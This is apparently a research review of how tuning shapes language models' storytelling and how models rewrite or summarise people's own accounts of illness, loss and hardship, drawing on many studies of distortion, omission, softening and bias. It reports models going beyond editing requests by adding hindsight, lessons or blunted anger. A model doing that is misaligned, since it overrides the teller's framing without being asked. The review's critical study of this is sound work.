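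|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base OLMo model wrote far more conflict than the human authors did, and the tuned model wrote far less than they did. Tuning also reduced conflict and surprise in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, so the pattern is not specific to OLMo. Sadness and warmth changed comparatively little after the first tuning step. Tuning mainly reduced friction between people and uncertainty about what would happen, and people who are still angry with a hospital or a relative need both in their accounts.

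The base model received only the unfinished story, while the tuned versions were also told to continue it, so the first step, from base to tuned model, combines the effects of tuning and the prompt. The study also measures the emotional tone of sentences, not how stories end. Other comparisons of base and tuned models measure variety or predictability and don't count endings either. The claim that tuning produces hopeful endings is therefore an inference, though a plausible one.

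### Story conventions in the training text

The simplest explanation is that models reproduce the plots that are most common in their training data. Rettberg and Wigers favour a version of this, suggesting that a model trained on self-published novels and scripts for Hallmark's sentimental television films would repeat their plots. They could not check, because OpenAI describes the training data only vaguely. The film summaries give the explanation some support, because people and GPT-4 used the same arc most often.

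How often a word appears in training data does not fully explain how often models use it. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for 20,000 stories with prompts such as "Write a story". Just over half featured a lighthouse, and 88.3 per cent contained at least one of eleven words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels, yet it was rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3's base model. Names are a poor guide to plots, however, because human writing contains a great many stories in which troubles come right in the end.

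A more complicated version of the explanation is that base models already have preferences, which tuning amplifies. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this on metaphors by tuning a small Llama base model on about a thousand examples, adding one metaphor for each of five subjects. When the added metaphor was the one the model already favoured, its share of the answers rose to between 48 and 92 per cent. When they added one comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not use it and still compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers. The model did learn an implausible metaphor after five to seven repetitions, so tuning can also introduce something new.

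Nobody has shown that endings behave like metaphors. If they do, a few example stories with happy endings would strengthen a tendency the base model already had, and a few bleak ones would hardly weaken it. To isolate the effect of training text, researchers could train otherwise identical base models on collections with different proportions of unresolved endings, then tune them all in the same way. A cheaper test would be to have existing base models finish stories about illness and loss, then compare their endings with the original endings and with those written by tuned models.

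### Preference tuning

Tian and colleagues suggested that training on human feedback had pushed GPT-4 towards a "positive, helpful" stance, but did not test this. People who compare two stories may choose the more familiar or satisfying one, which would teach the model to write more like it. McLean and colleagues found that American readers prefer accounts of trauma that end in redemption. If the people who rate model answers share that taste, preference tuning could pass it on to the model.

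OLMo's public training data shows that a small amount of material can have a large effect. Hamilton and Mimno found their eleven words in only 3,053 of about 79,000 stories used for tuning. The share rose from 3 per cent in the imitation step to 8 per cent in the preference step and 11 per cent in the final step, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. This rise is consistent with later tuning making a few stock elements dominant, but it does not prove that the preferences themselves caused that dominance.

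Researchers disagree about which training step narrows a model's output most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which the imitation step preserved variety and preference tuning reduced it. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the imitation step caused the largest drop on a story-writing task, and preference tuning narrowed the output further. The training data may explain the difference. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared two lines of OLMo 3 that went through the same steps with different data. Averaged over 15 tasks, the line trained to imitate the reasoning of two other models lost 62 per cent of its variety at the imitation step and 4 per cent at the preference step. The line with broader data lost 38 per cent and 23 per cent at the same steps. Preference tuning is therefore unlikely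 to be the only cause of sameness, and how much it contributes probably differs between companies.

A model's stories can lack variety without being hopeful, since it could write the same tragedy every time. An experiment on endings would need pairs of stories that are identical until the last paragraph, where one resolves and the other doesn't. Researchers could ask people which they prefer, then tune one copy of a model to favour resolved endings and another to favour open ones. If the two copies then ended new stories differently, the preferences used in tuning would be the cause. The size of the difference would also show how easily a developer could change the way a model ends its stories.

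### Safety training

Developers train models to avoid harmful or offensive material, and a model might learn from this to avoid dark plots in general. Hamilton and Mimno suggest a related explanation. Many of the stories in OLMo's tuning data contain adult content or copyrighted characters, so a model that avoids these may write about lighthouse keepers as the safest option. They leave the idea for future work.

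A role-play test described in *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) offers indirect evidence about where the preference comes from. Models played kind characters well and morally ambiguous ones badly, replacing subtle malice with plain aggression and deceit with moralising. The paper attributes this to story patterns in the training data, but safety training could produce the same result, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

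Some findings suggest that models do not simply avoid dark material. The five models in Russell and colleagues' study refused only 24 of more than 51,000 requests, and Gemini's stories were full of bleak settings. Li and colleagues found that tuning reduced sadness much less than it reduced conflict. Safety training may still affect how stories end, or how they treat violence and self-harm. Researchers could test this by tuning two copies of a model on the same data, leaving the safety examples out for one, and having both write about a divorce or a slow illness. Such stories contain nothing dangerous, so a difference in their endings would show that safety training also affects stories it was not meant to change.

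### Automated judges

Developers increasingly use models to grade other models' answers, and these grades can serve as training data. If graders score tidy stories higher, models trained on those grades may write more of them. The EQ-Bench scores suggest that graders do favour such stories, and so do results from OLMo 3. Karouzos and colleagues had each version of the model write 16 stories per prompt, and the number of effectively different stories fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 after tuning. A GPT-4.1 mini judge nevertheless chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Its individual choices may well have been right, since base models often write badly, but a judge that sees one pair at a time cannot detect a plot shared by hundreds of stories.

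*StoryAlign* (2026) reports a related weakness in reward models, the programs that score answers during tuning. They scored fluency more accurately than creativity or characterisation, and tended to give fluent stories higher scores. An account that breaks off, repeats itself or contradicts itself would probably score badly, although the breaks, repetitions and contradictions may be its truest features.

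Tuning doesn't necessarily change a model's writing and its judgements in the same way. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of small open models, using the base and tuned versions both to write stories and to judge them. Tuning made the stories more predictable, by 7 to 9 per cent in one family and about 24 per cent in the other. But when asked which story was better, the tuned models favoured predictable stories hardly more than the base models did. The estimated increase was under one percentage point, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about five points. Predictability here means how easily a model can guess the next word, so a judge could be neutral about that and still prefer a story in which the patient recovers.

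Researchers could ask automated judges and human readers to choose between stories that differ only in their endings. If the judges chose the resolved version more often, researchers could then tune one copy of a model on the judges' choices and another on the readers'. Comparing the endings that the two copies write would show how much the judges add to people's existing preference for resolved endings.

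### What developers ask of their models

Published guidelines state what a company wants, which may differ from what training produces. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, aims for models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it wants models to obey a chain of command even where some people would object to the outcome, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". The chain of command covers the Model Spec and requests from the company, developers and users.

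OpenAI argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of the social good, the company would be deciding moral questions for a great many people. The preamble to the Model Spec, which sets out broader aims, still matters where the rest of the document is ambiguous.

A rule that models follow the user's instructions favours the teller's version of a life story. If someone asks for clearer sentences and the model also replaces a bitter last line with a grateful one, it has gone beyond the instruction. The rule is harder to apply to a request to "write my story", because the teller has not said how it should end. The model then has to infer what the teller would want, ask, or use its default plot.

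## What changes when a model rewrites someone's own account

*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared 300 first-person stories people had told about their own lives with rewrites by three leading models. The rewrites were more formal than the originals and more like one another, and their narrators spoke with more hindsight. This is the closest evidence on whether models fit personal accounts to story templates, although the study did not count lessons or happy endings.

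### Nine rewrites of each story

The stories came from EmpathicStories, a collection of transcribed oral histories, written recollections and posts from Reddit and Facebook. The sampled stories averaged 244 words. They cover happy events as well as hard ones, and van Nuenen gives no separate results for illness or bereavement.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story three times, using a different prompt each time, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. The first prompt asked the model to improve the story "while preserving its meaning". The second asked only for a rewrite. The third asked for an improvement that preserved "the author's voice and emotional tone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

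Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style that earlier research had linked to voice and formality. To compare features as different as commas and pronouns, the study reports effect sizes (d), which divide the average change by the standard deviation. If the originals averaged eight commas and typically varied from that by about four, rewrites averaging twelve would have a d of 1. By convention, 0.8 or more is large. A large d doesn't mean that a reader would notice or mind the change. The table gives six of the 13 features for the first prompt, averaged over the three models.

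| Feature | Average change | d |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Words associated with emotion | +14% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | −0.57 |
| Contractions such as "can't" | −31% | −0.48 |

Each of the 13 features moved in the same direction for all three models, though by different amounts. Ignoring direction, the average effect was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. The average effect was 1.16 for a plain rewrite request and 1.11 for the first prompt, so leaving out the word "improve" made little difference. Written recollections, which were already fairly formal, changed less than Reddit posts and transcribed speech, so someone who writes the way they talk should expect a bigger change.

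The rewrites also lost much of what made each writer's style distinctive. Van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its source by style alone, using letter patterns and word length. This method correctly matched 14.3 per cent of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7 per cent of Claude's and 1.0 per cent of Gemini's, compared with 0.3 per cent expected from guessing among the 300 sources. A human reader could easily match most of them from the events, which the models largely kept. Software that scores similarity of meaning rated the rewrites as close to the originals, and van Nuenen concludes that the models changed form much more than content. But such scores can miss a change of framing.

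The rise in emotion words matters when tellers have left their feelings out, because the model changes how they chose to tell the story. Labov thought that the plainest accounts move listeners most. The study counts words for grief and anger together with words for joy, so the increase does not mean that the stories became more cheerful.

### A narrator who has already understood

Van Nuenen also measured five features of narrative stance, meaning where narrators place themselves in relation to events and how they explain those events. The table shows the results for the first prompt and for the prompt with an instruction to preserve the author's voice.

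| Feature | Examples | d, "improve" | d, "preserve the voice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract nouns | "situation", "realization" | +0.58 | +0.14 |
| Retrospective framing | "looking back", "I now realize" | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Causal connectives | "because", "as a result" | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Clauses about actions or perceptions | verbs such as "walk" and "hear" | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| First-person action | "I walked", "I saw" | −0.29 | −0.20 |

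In an invented example, a teller writes, "I sat in the car because I couldn't face the ward." A rewrite with all five of these changes might be "Looking back, my avoidance was a reaction to the situation." The rewrite adds hindsight and three abstract nouns, and drops the car, the ward and the word "because". Van Nuenen describes the narrator of the rewrites as someone "who has already understood".

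When a model adds "I now realize" to someone's account, it moves the account towards a resolved story. The phrase implies that the person is looking back from a later point, when the events make some sense. A person telling what Frank called a chaos story has not reached that point, and neither has someone in the first month after a diagnosis. The rewrite therefore gives them a distance from events that they may not have. A lesson or a redemption sequence usually needs the same distance, so the added hindsight supplies part of the structure for those endings.

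Hindsight can be bitter, so it does not by itself make an account redemptive. Someone who writes "I now realize the doctors had stopped listening" is looking back on events without finding anything good in them. The study did not code whether accounts described good coming from bad, and one of its results is slight evidence against a shift toward redemption. Sagi and Jones argued that redemptive accounts contain reasoning about how good came of the trouble, and the words that usually express such reasoning became less common in the rewrites.

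These effects are small to medium, and weaker than most of the style effects. Van Nuenen averages them over the three models and doesn't report how many stories gained a phrase such as "I now realize". Some of the change may also result from counting causal connectives, retrospective phrases and first-person actions per sentence, because the models changed the number of sentences. Claude added about nine sentences per story, so its rate of "because" would fall even if it kept every instance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini removed four or five, which would raise the rate of any retrospective phrase they kept. The number of sentences doesn't affect the counts of abstract nouns and of clauses about actions.

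### A breakup, before and after

One of van Nuenen's examples is by someone who had recently left school and split up with a boyfriend. The writer puts the agreement and the pain in one long sentence, saying the couple parted on good terms, "agreeing that we have a reoccurring issue we argue over" and are not mature enough to solve, "but I'm absolutely broken". Given the first prompt, GPT-5.4 divided this into three sentences. The second begins "It was a mutual decision, made over the phone", and the third is "Even so, I am absolutely broken."

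Van Nuenen argues that the original's breathless syntax conveys how overwhelmed the writer is, and that the rewrite replaces it with composed reflection. "I can't stop crying" becomes "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds calmer.

The tense changes too. The writer says the couple "have" an issue they argue over, but the model writes "there was a recurring issue we kept arguing about", so a problem the writer described as current is now in the past. The model also makes some explanations more explicit and others less. It adds a "because" to say why the couple split up, which the original only implied. But it changes "As I've left school, I don't have many friends" to "Since leaving school, I have not had many friends", which could be about timing instead of cause.

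The rewrite shows that a model can make an account much tidier without resolving it or adding comfort. The writer is still lost, hurt and crying at the end, and has learned nothing. Van Nuenen picked examples that showed large changes, so this rewrite is unlikely to be unusually faithful, although GPT-5.4 changed the stories least on average.

Another example comes closer to adding growth, because Gemini strengthened a lesson the speaker had already drawn. A health insurance executive ended some career advice with "Those growth opportunities are so important in life." Gemini, asked only to rewrite the passage, changed this to a claim that unexpected opportunities are "what drives the most important growth in our lives". Nothing bad had happened to the executive, so this is not a redemption sequence, but the same kind of edit to an account of hardship would overstate what the teller had gained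 from it.

### Asking a model to keep the voice

The prompt to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect across the 13 style features by about a third, from 1.11 to 0.76. All three models improved by roughly similar proportions, so Gemini's rewrites with this prompt (0.97) still changed the style more than GPT-5.4's without it (0.60). For someone who wants to keep their own style, the choice of model may matter more than the instruction.

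The instruction affected some features much more than others. The increases in emotion words and word length shrank by about 55 per cent, but the losses of first-person pronouns and of small grammatical words such as "the" and "of" shrank by only 10 to 15 per cent. Van Nuenen suggests that the instruction is better at limiting what models add than at preventing what they remove. The stance results only partly fit this explanation. Most of the increase in abstract nouns disappeared, but two-thirds of the increase in retrospective phrases, which are also additions, remained. Causal connectives hardly recovered at all. With the instruction, the rewrites kept more of the action but still had extra hindsight and fewer explicit reasons.

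In one case, the instruction to preserve the author's voice seems to have encouraged embellishment. In the original, the writer noticed that a stranger on a chat server had changed their name to "disgusting trash", wrote to ask if they were okay, and was delighted to have made someone's day better. Claude added "Something inside me shifted." It also said the writer had a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see other people doing well, and described the happiness as "Not proud, not accomplished", a distinction the writer never made.

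Part of this has a basis in the source, because the writer had said that they love to keep everyone around them happy, but the inner shift does not. Claude added that small turning point, of the sort found in redemptive stories, while following an instruction to stay faithful. In a story about a parent's death, readers would take the same sentence to mean that the loss had changed the teller.

Claude's rewrites also became more alike when the prompt asked it to preserve the voice. The general request to improve had reduced the variation between stories on 45 of 58 measures of style, and the request to preserve the voice reduced it on 55. GPT-5.4 and Gemini showed little change of this kind. Claude may have responded to the word "voice" by writing in a literary voice of its own. Van Nuenen offers a similar explanation as speculation.

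### Essays that lose their position

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied arguments instead of personal stories in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. Researchers can check whether a rewrite changed an argument's position, which is loosely comparable to the framing of a life story. But an essay about cars is less personal than an account of a miscarriage, and models may treat the two differently.

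In the first study, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to use however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the 45 people who had no model. The rest let it write much of the text. Essays that took no side were 69 per cent more common among these heavy users than among people without a model. The heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the others.

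Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, and might have written neutral essays without it. The result therefore does not prove that the model changed anyone's position. The finding about satisfaction is still a useful warning that tellers may be happy with a story that they do not think sounds like them.

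The second study used 86 essays that university students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. These were small, cheap models that newer ones have since replaced.

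The models made larger changes to the drafts than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' changes varied. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent, whereas the students' use of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5 per cent. The models also increased both positive and negative language, which made the essays more emotional overall.

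One student ended the first draft of an essay by calling self-driving cars "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept that sentence in the revision. GPT-5-mini, asked to revise for grammar, wrote that the cars are "likely to be more of a hindrance", limited this to "the near term", and recommended "cautious, well-regulated testing". These changes turned the student's rejection of the technology into an argument for delaying it. A similar change to a story about chronic pain would turn "this will not get better" into "this may take time".

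### Requests for small corrections

Abdulhai and colleagues say that models change an essay's meaning even when people ask only for grammar corrections or minimal edits. Their appendix weakens both claims. The prompt for a "minimal" edit was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the length but not the amount of rewriting. Results from that prompt don't show what a model does when someone asks it to change as little as possible.

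The grammar prompt asked for a revision "for grammar", but in the main comparison the researchers also gave the models the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence. A model that acted on those comments was partly doing what it had been asked to do. When the researchers left the comments out, the essays' meaning changed much less. On a scale where zero means no change, the shift fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini. The comments may also explain why the essay about self-driving cars changed.

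A stricter request for corrections can limit what a model changes. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) gave small open models thousands of tweets, online comments, requests and short reactions to news stories. One prompt told the models to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation and "not change anything else". They changed between 2 and 6 per cent of the words and word fragments in each message. A program trained to judge how hostile, polite or distressed a writer sounds judged the corrected messages about as accurately as the originals.

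The effects of a general request to "polish" a message varied widely between models. Qwen3-14B changed 10 per cent of the text and kept nearly all of the emotional signals. Llama-3.1-8B changed 36 per cent, and the reading program lost more than half of its ability to rank messages by hostility. Llama turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a remark that another incident was only a matter of time. This directly threatens an angry teller's framing, because it removes both the anger and the person it is aimed at.

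Distress followed a different pattern. After Llama polished them, messages from fairly calm writers sounded much more distressed and messages from very distressed writers sounded slightly more so, which narrowed the difference between the two groups. However, these writers were reacting to other people's troubles in the news, and only programs judged the polished versions, so human readers of an illness story might respond differently.

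Chen and Chen also asked the models to keep the writer's exact tone, including how angry or distressed it sounded. Qwen3-14B complied by changing only 2 per cent of the text. Llama changed as much of the text as before and kept more of the hostility, but distress was no easier to recognise than after ordinary polishing. Both models are small and fairly old, so these figures are a poor guide to current chatbots. But they suggest that a rewrite keeps the writer's tone mainly when it leaves most of the writer's words unchanged.

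Larger models can still correct too much. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a plain instruction to make minimal edits, scored 64.9 on a standard grammar test, almost 14 points below the best specialised system. The paper suggests that such instructions fail partly because they set a goal without specifying which edits are allowed. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes having a model correct the same text several times and keeping only the edits that recur. Neither paper tests life stories, where a repeated phrase or an unfinished sentence may be deliberate.

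### What tellers say about the result

People can judge whether a rewrite of their own account kept what they meant, which word counts don't measure. In *The Labor of Storytelling*, Goel, Mott and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans with chronic illnesses about using AI to explain their condition to doctors, employers and family. The researchers built a trial tool that turned each person's account into three versions, modelled on Frank's restitution, chaos and quest stories, and listed what each version had left out.

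Participants found the alternatives useful as starting points, but often wanted to combine parts of several versions or keep their own wording. One participant said that AI writing can lose the tone and humour and "doesn't sound like me". Another felt the text was still her own, because the system was "only giving back what I put in". The interviews do not show how common either reaction is, or whether the versions that felt authentic had kept the teller's framing.

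Editing a model's draft may not bring back the teller's style either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited model-written drafts for tasks where personal style mattered to them. Their edits moved the drafts towards their own style, but the drafts remained closer to the model's. Many participants still felt that the result represented them. The study did not measure framing, but if the same happens there, a teller's approval would be weak evidence that a rewrite is faithful.

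The clearest complaint about an imposed happy ending comes from a study that instructed the model to make stories more constructive. *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o, instructed to keep the writer's style, then rewrote each account using cognitive reframing, a therapeutic technique for replacing harmful interpretations with more balanced ones. The sessions took place in 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o.

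After reading the new version, 75 per cent of participants reported less intense emotion. The study had no comparison group, so some of the relief may have come from writing the account or from the passing of time. On five-point scales, participants rated the new version an average of 1.93 points lower than their own account for feeling like theirs, and 1.29 points lower for matching their current self. They rated it 0.61 points higher for matching the person they hoped to be.

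One participant had described her worry and the obstacles she faced until the last moment. She said the rewrite reduced this to "Oh, it had a happy ending" and smoothed over "all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". Another had written about visa problems that kept him from visiting his family. The model suggested he could find ways to stay connected, which he called "empty talk" because the obstacle was outside his control. Other participants welcomed the new perspective, and one said it felt like giving herself guidance.

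The study shows that some people recognise and dislike a resolution in their story that they did not write, even when the rewriting technique is intended to help them. However, the researchers chose the direction of the story, so the study does not show that a model asked for ordinary editing would add such a resolution.

### Lessons and hope that nobody has counted

A search of research preprints found no study that counts how often models add lessons, hope or growth when they rewrite people's own accounts of illness or loss. Medical or psychology journals may contain one.

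The closest available count is of clinical facts that models added. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote accounts in a patient's voice as clinical summaries, cutting them from well over 250 words to about 170. In 34 per cent of one set of rewrites, the model gave a numeric age that the account had not stated. Each clinically relevant addition made a correct answer to a medical question slightly less likely. The models were filling in what a clinical summary normally contains. A model could similarly add a lesson to an account of recovery because such stories normally end with one, but the study did not test this.

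Researchers could begin with Van Nuenen's published rewrites and the original stories, which are also public. Two coders who didn't know which version was which could look for redemption sequences in both, as Sagi and Jones's coders did with the teachers' accounts. Counting the stories that gained or lost one would show how often these models added or removed redemption. The sample contains stories of every kind, so a study of illness and loss would need its own collection. It would also need human editors working from the same instructions as a comparison, because people who tidy other people's stories may add hopeful endings too.

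## What is lost when a model summarises or interprets a life story

A summary of a long account discards most of it. Choosing what to keep can fit the account to a story template even if every sentence in the summary is true. Suppose a teller writes: "My brother and I ran the shop together for nine years. He died after the hospital sent him home twice. I've kept the shop going, but I haven't forgiven them and I don't sleep." One accurate summary is "The writer ran a shop with a brother for nine years and has kept it going since he died." This omits the hospital, the anger and the sleeplessness, and turns the account into a story about overcoming loss.

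The table uses this invented account to separate four things that can happen to a teller's framing.

| Outcome | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out an event, feeling or judgement | "The writer has kept the shop going since he died." |
| Softening | Keeps it, but in weaker or vaguer words | "The brother died after difficulties with his care, which has affected the writer's sleep." |
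| Positive gloss | Finds something good that the teller did not | "By keeping the shop open, the writer honours the brother's memory and shows resilience." |
| Refusal | Declines to write about the account | "I can't help with this content." |

Someone who reads only the summary may suspect that the model has added an interpretation, but can't notice an omission without the original account. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who used models to analyse interviews or records. The people whose accounts were analysed had not asked a model for help, and the accounts were usually much longer than anything someone would paste into a chatbot.

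### Whole lives in five to seven sentences

The most relevant study is *Whose Story Gets Told?* by Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, including McAdams (2026). In 154 interviews, Black and white American adults described their lives as the chapters of a book, in about 3,000 words on average. Three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, summarised each description five times. Each summary had to be five to seven sentences and include a list of the person's core values, which the researchers treated as themes. The study did not test the larger models behind popular chatbots because an agreement to protect the interviewees' privacy ruled out commercial services.

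Software compared the summaries with what the interviewees had said, measuring shared wording, similarity of meaning, emotional language, and how warm or competent each person appeared. Three psychology students who worked with these interviews also read eight of them in full and rated the summaries.

The students repeatedly commented that the models omitted or glossed over serious events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. A summary of another reported the murder of the interviewee's father matter-of-factly. One woman had spoken in depth about being molested as a child, but the summary of her interview did not mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain this last omission, but they did not test the idea.

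Eight interviews are too few to show how often this happens. The students also assumed at first that the summaries covered the entire interviews rather than just the chapters. The researchers removed the comments affected by this misunderstanding and still found the same complaint throughout the rest.

One woman's story shows what a model's summary can leave out. A summary written by a person says that her parents struggled for money, both her brothers had severe health problems, she did not take her first job because the training overwhelmed her, and she and her future husband once broke up. Llama-3.1-8B's summary omits all of this. It says she had a "happy and relatively simple childhood", excelled at work, raised three children and looks forward to new interests. The themes it lists include determination, resilience and personal growth, although it leaves out most of the troubles that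 would have required resilience.

The woman did describe a very happy childhood and called motherhood the highlight of her life. The human summary is also much longer, so it had more room for setbacks, but Llama's summary still had room for ballroom dancing. Llama also wrote that she "faced challenges in learning about the facts of life, but eventually thrived" at her Catholic school. In the human summary, she is unnerved when friends tell her about sex, and a later chapter describes how much she enjoyed a different school, with nothing connecting the two. Llama joined these separate memories with "but eventually", which turned them into a small redemption sequence.

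### Why theme counts are not enough

The models identified resilience, family and personal growth as themes most often. Subbiah and colleagues connect this with models' tendency to end invented stories with growth, which Tian and colleagues had described. The counts alone cannot establish that connection, because the interviewees may really have talked about resilience and growth. The researchers acknowledge that the counts combine what people said with whatever the models added.

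The prompt may also have encouraged some of the omissions, as well as the themes. The models had to focus on the question "How does this person find meaning in life?" and then list core values. Resilience is a more obvious answer to that request than a brother's death.

The researchers tested for one kind of bias by having the models summarise the same transcripts again, with an added sentence giving the interviewee's race and gender. Since nothing else changed, a consistent shift in the themes must come from that sentence. This comparison doesn't measure whether the models found too much resilience to begin with. To test that, researchers could have people list core values from the same transcripts under the same instructions. They could also change the question to "What has this person lost?" and see whether resilience still came first.

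The measures of emotional language have a similar weakness. Most scores were higher in the summaries than in the transcripts, but Subbiah and colleagues note that summaries convey more information in fewer words. Speech is full of neutral filler, and removing it raises the share of emotional words without changing what the speaker meant.

### Differences by race and gender

When the added sentence identified the interviewee as a Black man, all three models listed self-awareness or growth less often. A model could therefore leave out a man's own description of how he changed because of a label, which would distort his account as much as adding growth he had not described. Llama-3.1-8B also listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women, and Llama-3.2-3B listed perseverance less often for Black women.

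Other differences appeared without the label. The wording of white men's stories became more positive in summary than that of some other groups' stories, and their summaries gained the most in apparent competence. Black men's summaries gained in warmth, but the students found racial stereotypes in some of them and none in the summaries of white interviewees. They also found more gender stereotypes in summaries of men than of women. Many of the measured differences were small, and the students' ratings again cover only eight people.

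Some distortions made a life look worse. One Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, which became "hatred for white people" in a summary. Another man described early success at school and a later addiction connected with his family. In the summary, addiction had dominated his whole life, and both his early success and his family's part in what followed were missing. The story therefore lost the turn from good to bad that had made it a contamination sequence.

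Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made otherwise identical male and female versions of 617 care records of older people in London. Any consistent difference between a model's summaries of the two versions therefore came from the model.

Google's Gemma described one 84-year-old man as living alone with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes were about a woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." The man's summary listed needs, while the woman's was close to an overcoming story. In another pair of summaries, the man's named delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, where the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications" in her "healthcare journey".

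Gemma seldom invented anything. Rickman searched nearly 30,000 summaries by four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a condition. The gender differences arose mainly because Gemma left out women's specific problems. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of the measures, so not all models have this fault. Both models are small and date from 2024. Social workers wrote the original notes, so the study tested how models summarise a professional's description of need, not an older person's own account.

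### When exclusion becomes a "barrier"

Softening is easiest to see when the summary is next to the original words. Sylwia Frankowska-Takhari, an accessibility specialist at the publisher Springer Nature, made this comparison in a 2026 post for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. She pasted passages from two published studies of disabled academics into Microsoft Copilot and asked it to summarise the key themes.

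| Disabled academics' words | Copilot's summary |
|---|---|
| "kicked out of my doctoral program when I was diagnosed with schizophrenia" | "identity disruption and emotional strain" |
| "It's very much you're on your own" | "administrative barriers and the burden of self-advocacy" |
| "it presumes that you're able to put in a 60-hour week" | "cultural norms of overwork and inflexibility" |

Frankowska-Takhari calls this "moral compression". The themes of the testimony survive, but its emotional force and its criticism of institutions are weakened. In the first pair, a university expelled someone, but the summary presents this as something that happened to the person's identity and feelings, so nobody is to blame any longer. The third pair changes less, since "overwork" still refers to a fault in academic life.

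The exercise is an illustration rather than a measurement, because it used one request to one product. Frankowska-Takhari, who describes the work as exploratory, also chose which results to show. Copilot was summarising several passages together, so its sentences may not have been paraphrases of the remarks beside them. Asking for "key themes" also invites abstract nouns, and nobody gave a human editor the same request for comparison.

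The nearest measurement is in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025). GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and another model labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in about 22 per cent of cases. Among the news interviews, between 9 and 13 per cent went from negative to neutral, depending on the model, and less than 1 per cent went from negative to positive. Among the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

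These models made both complaints and praise more neutral, and rarely turned a complaint into something positive. This is a reason to count softening separately from positive gloss, because a study that measured only added cheerfulness would miss most of the changes. However, another 7 to 9 per cent of the news interviews shifted from neutral to negative. News interviews and electronics reviews are also very different from accounts of bereavement, and the models are old.

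*Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and GPT-4o analyses of interviews with 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for fistula, an injury that commonly causes incontinence. It found both softening and omission in GPT-4o's analysis. GPT-4o grouped the women's feelings under "emotional impact" or "emotional distress", while the human researchers' themes included "self-hatred".

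In one passage that GPT-4o quoted, a woman recalls people telling her that she could not heal and was meant to die. The quotation ends just before she asks herself, in the next sentence of the transcript, why she should not kill herself. The quotation is accurate, but a reader learns only how cruel others were, not how their cruelty affected her. The study does not establish why the model ended the quotation there.

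GPT-4o also shortened a woman's account of drying soiled cloths where new neighbours could see and smell them. The shortened quotation omits what smells, so the reason for her shame is lost. Pechilis and colleagues judged GPT-4o's summaries generally accurate but impersonal, though knowing which analysis was which may have influenced their judgement. In the first of two analyses, half of GPT-4o's quotations about living with fistula did not appear in the transcripts, which is a fault regardless of taste. One of these quotations referred to the supposed speaker in the third person.

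### Refusals to read about violence

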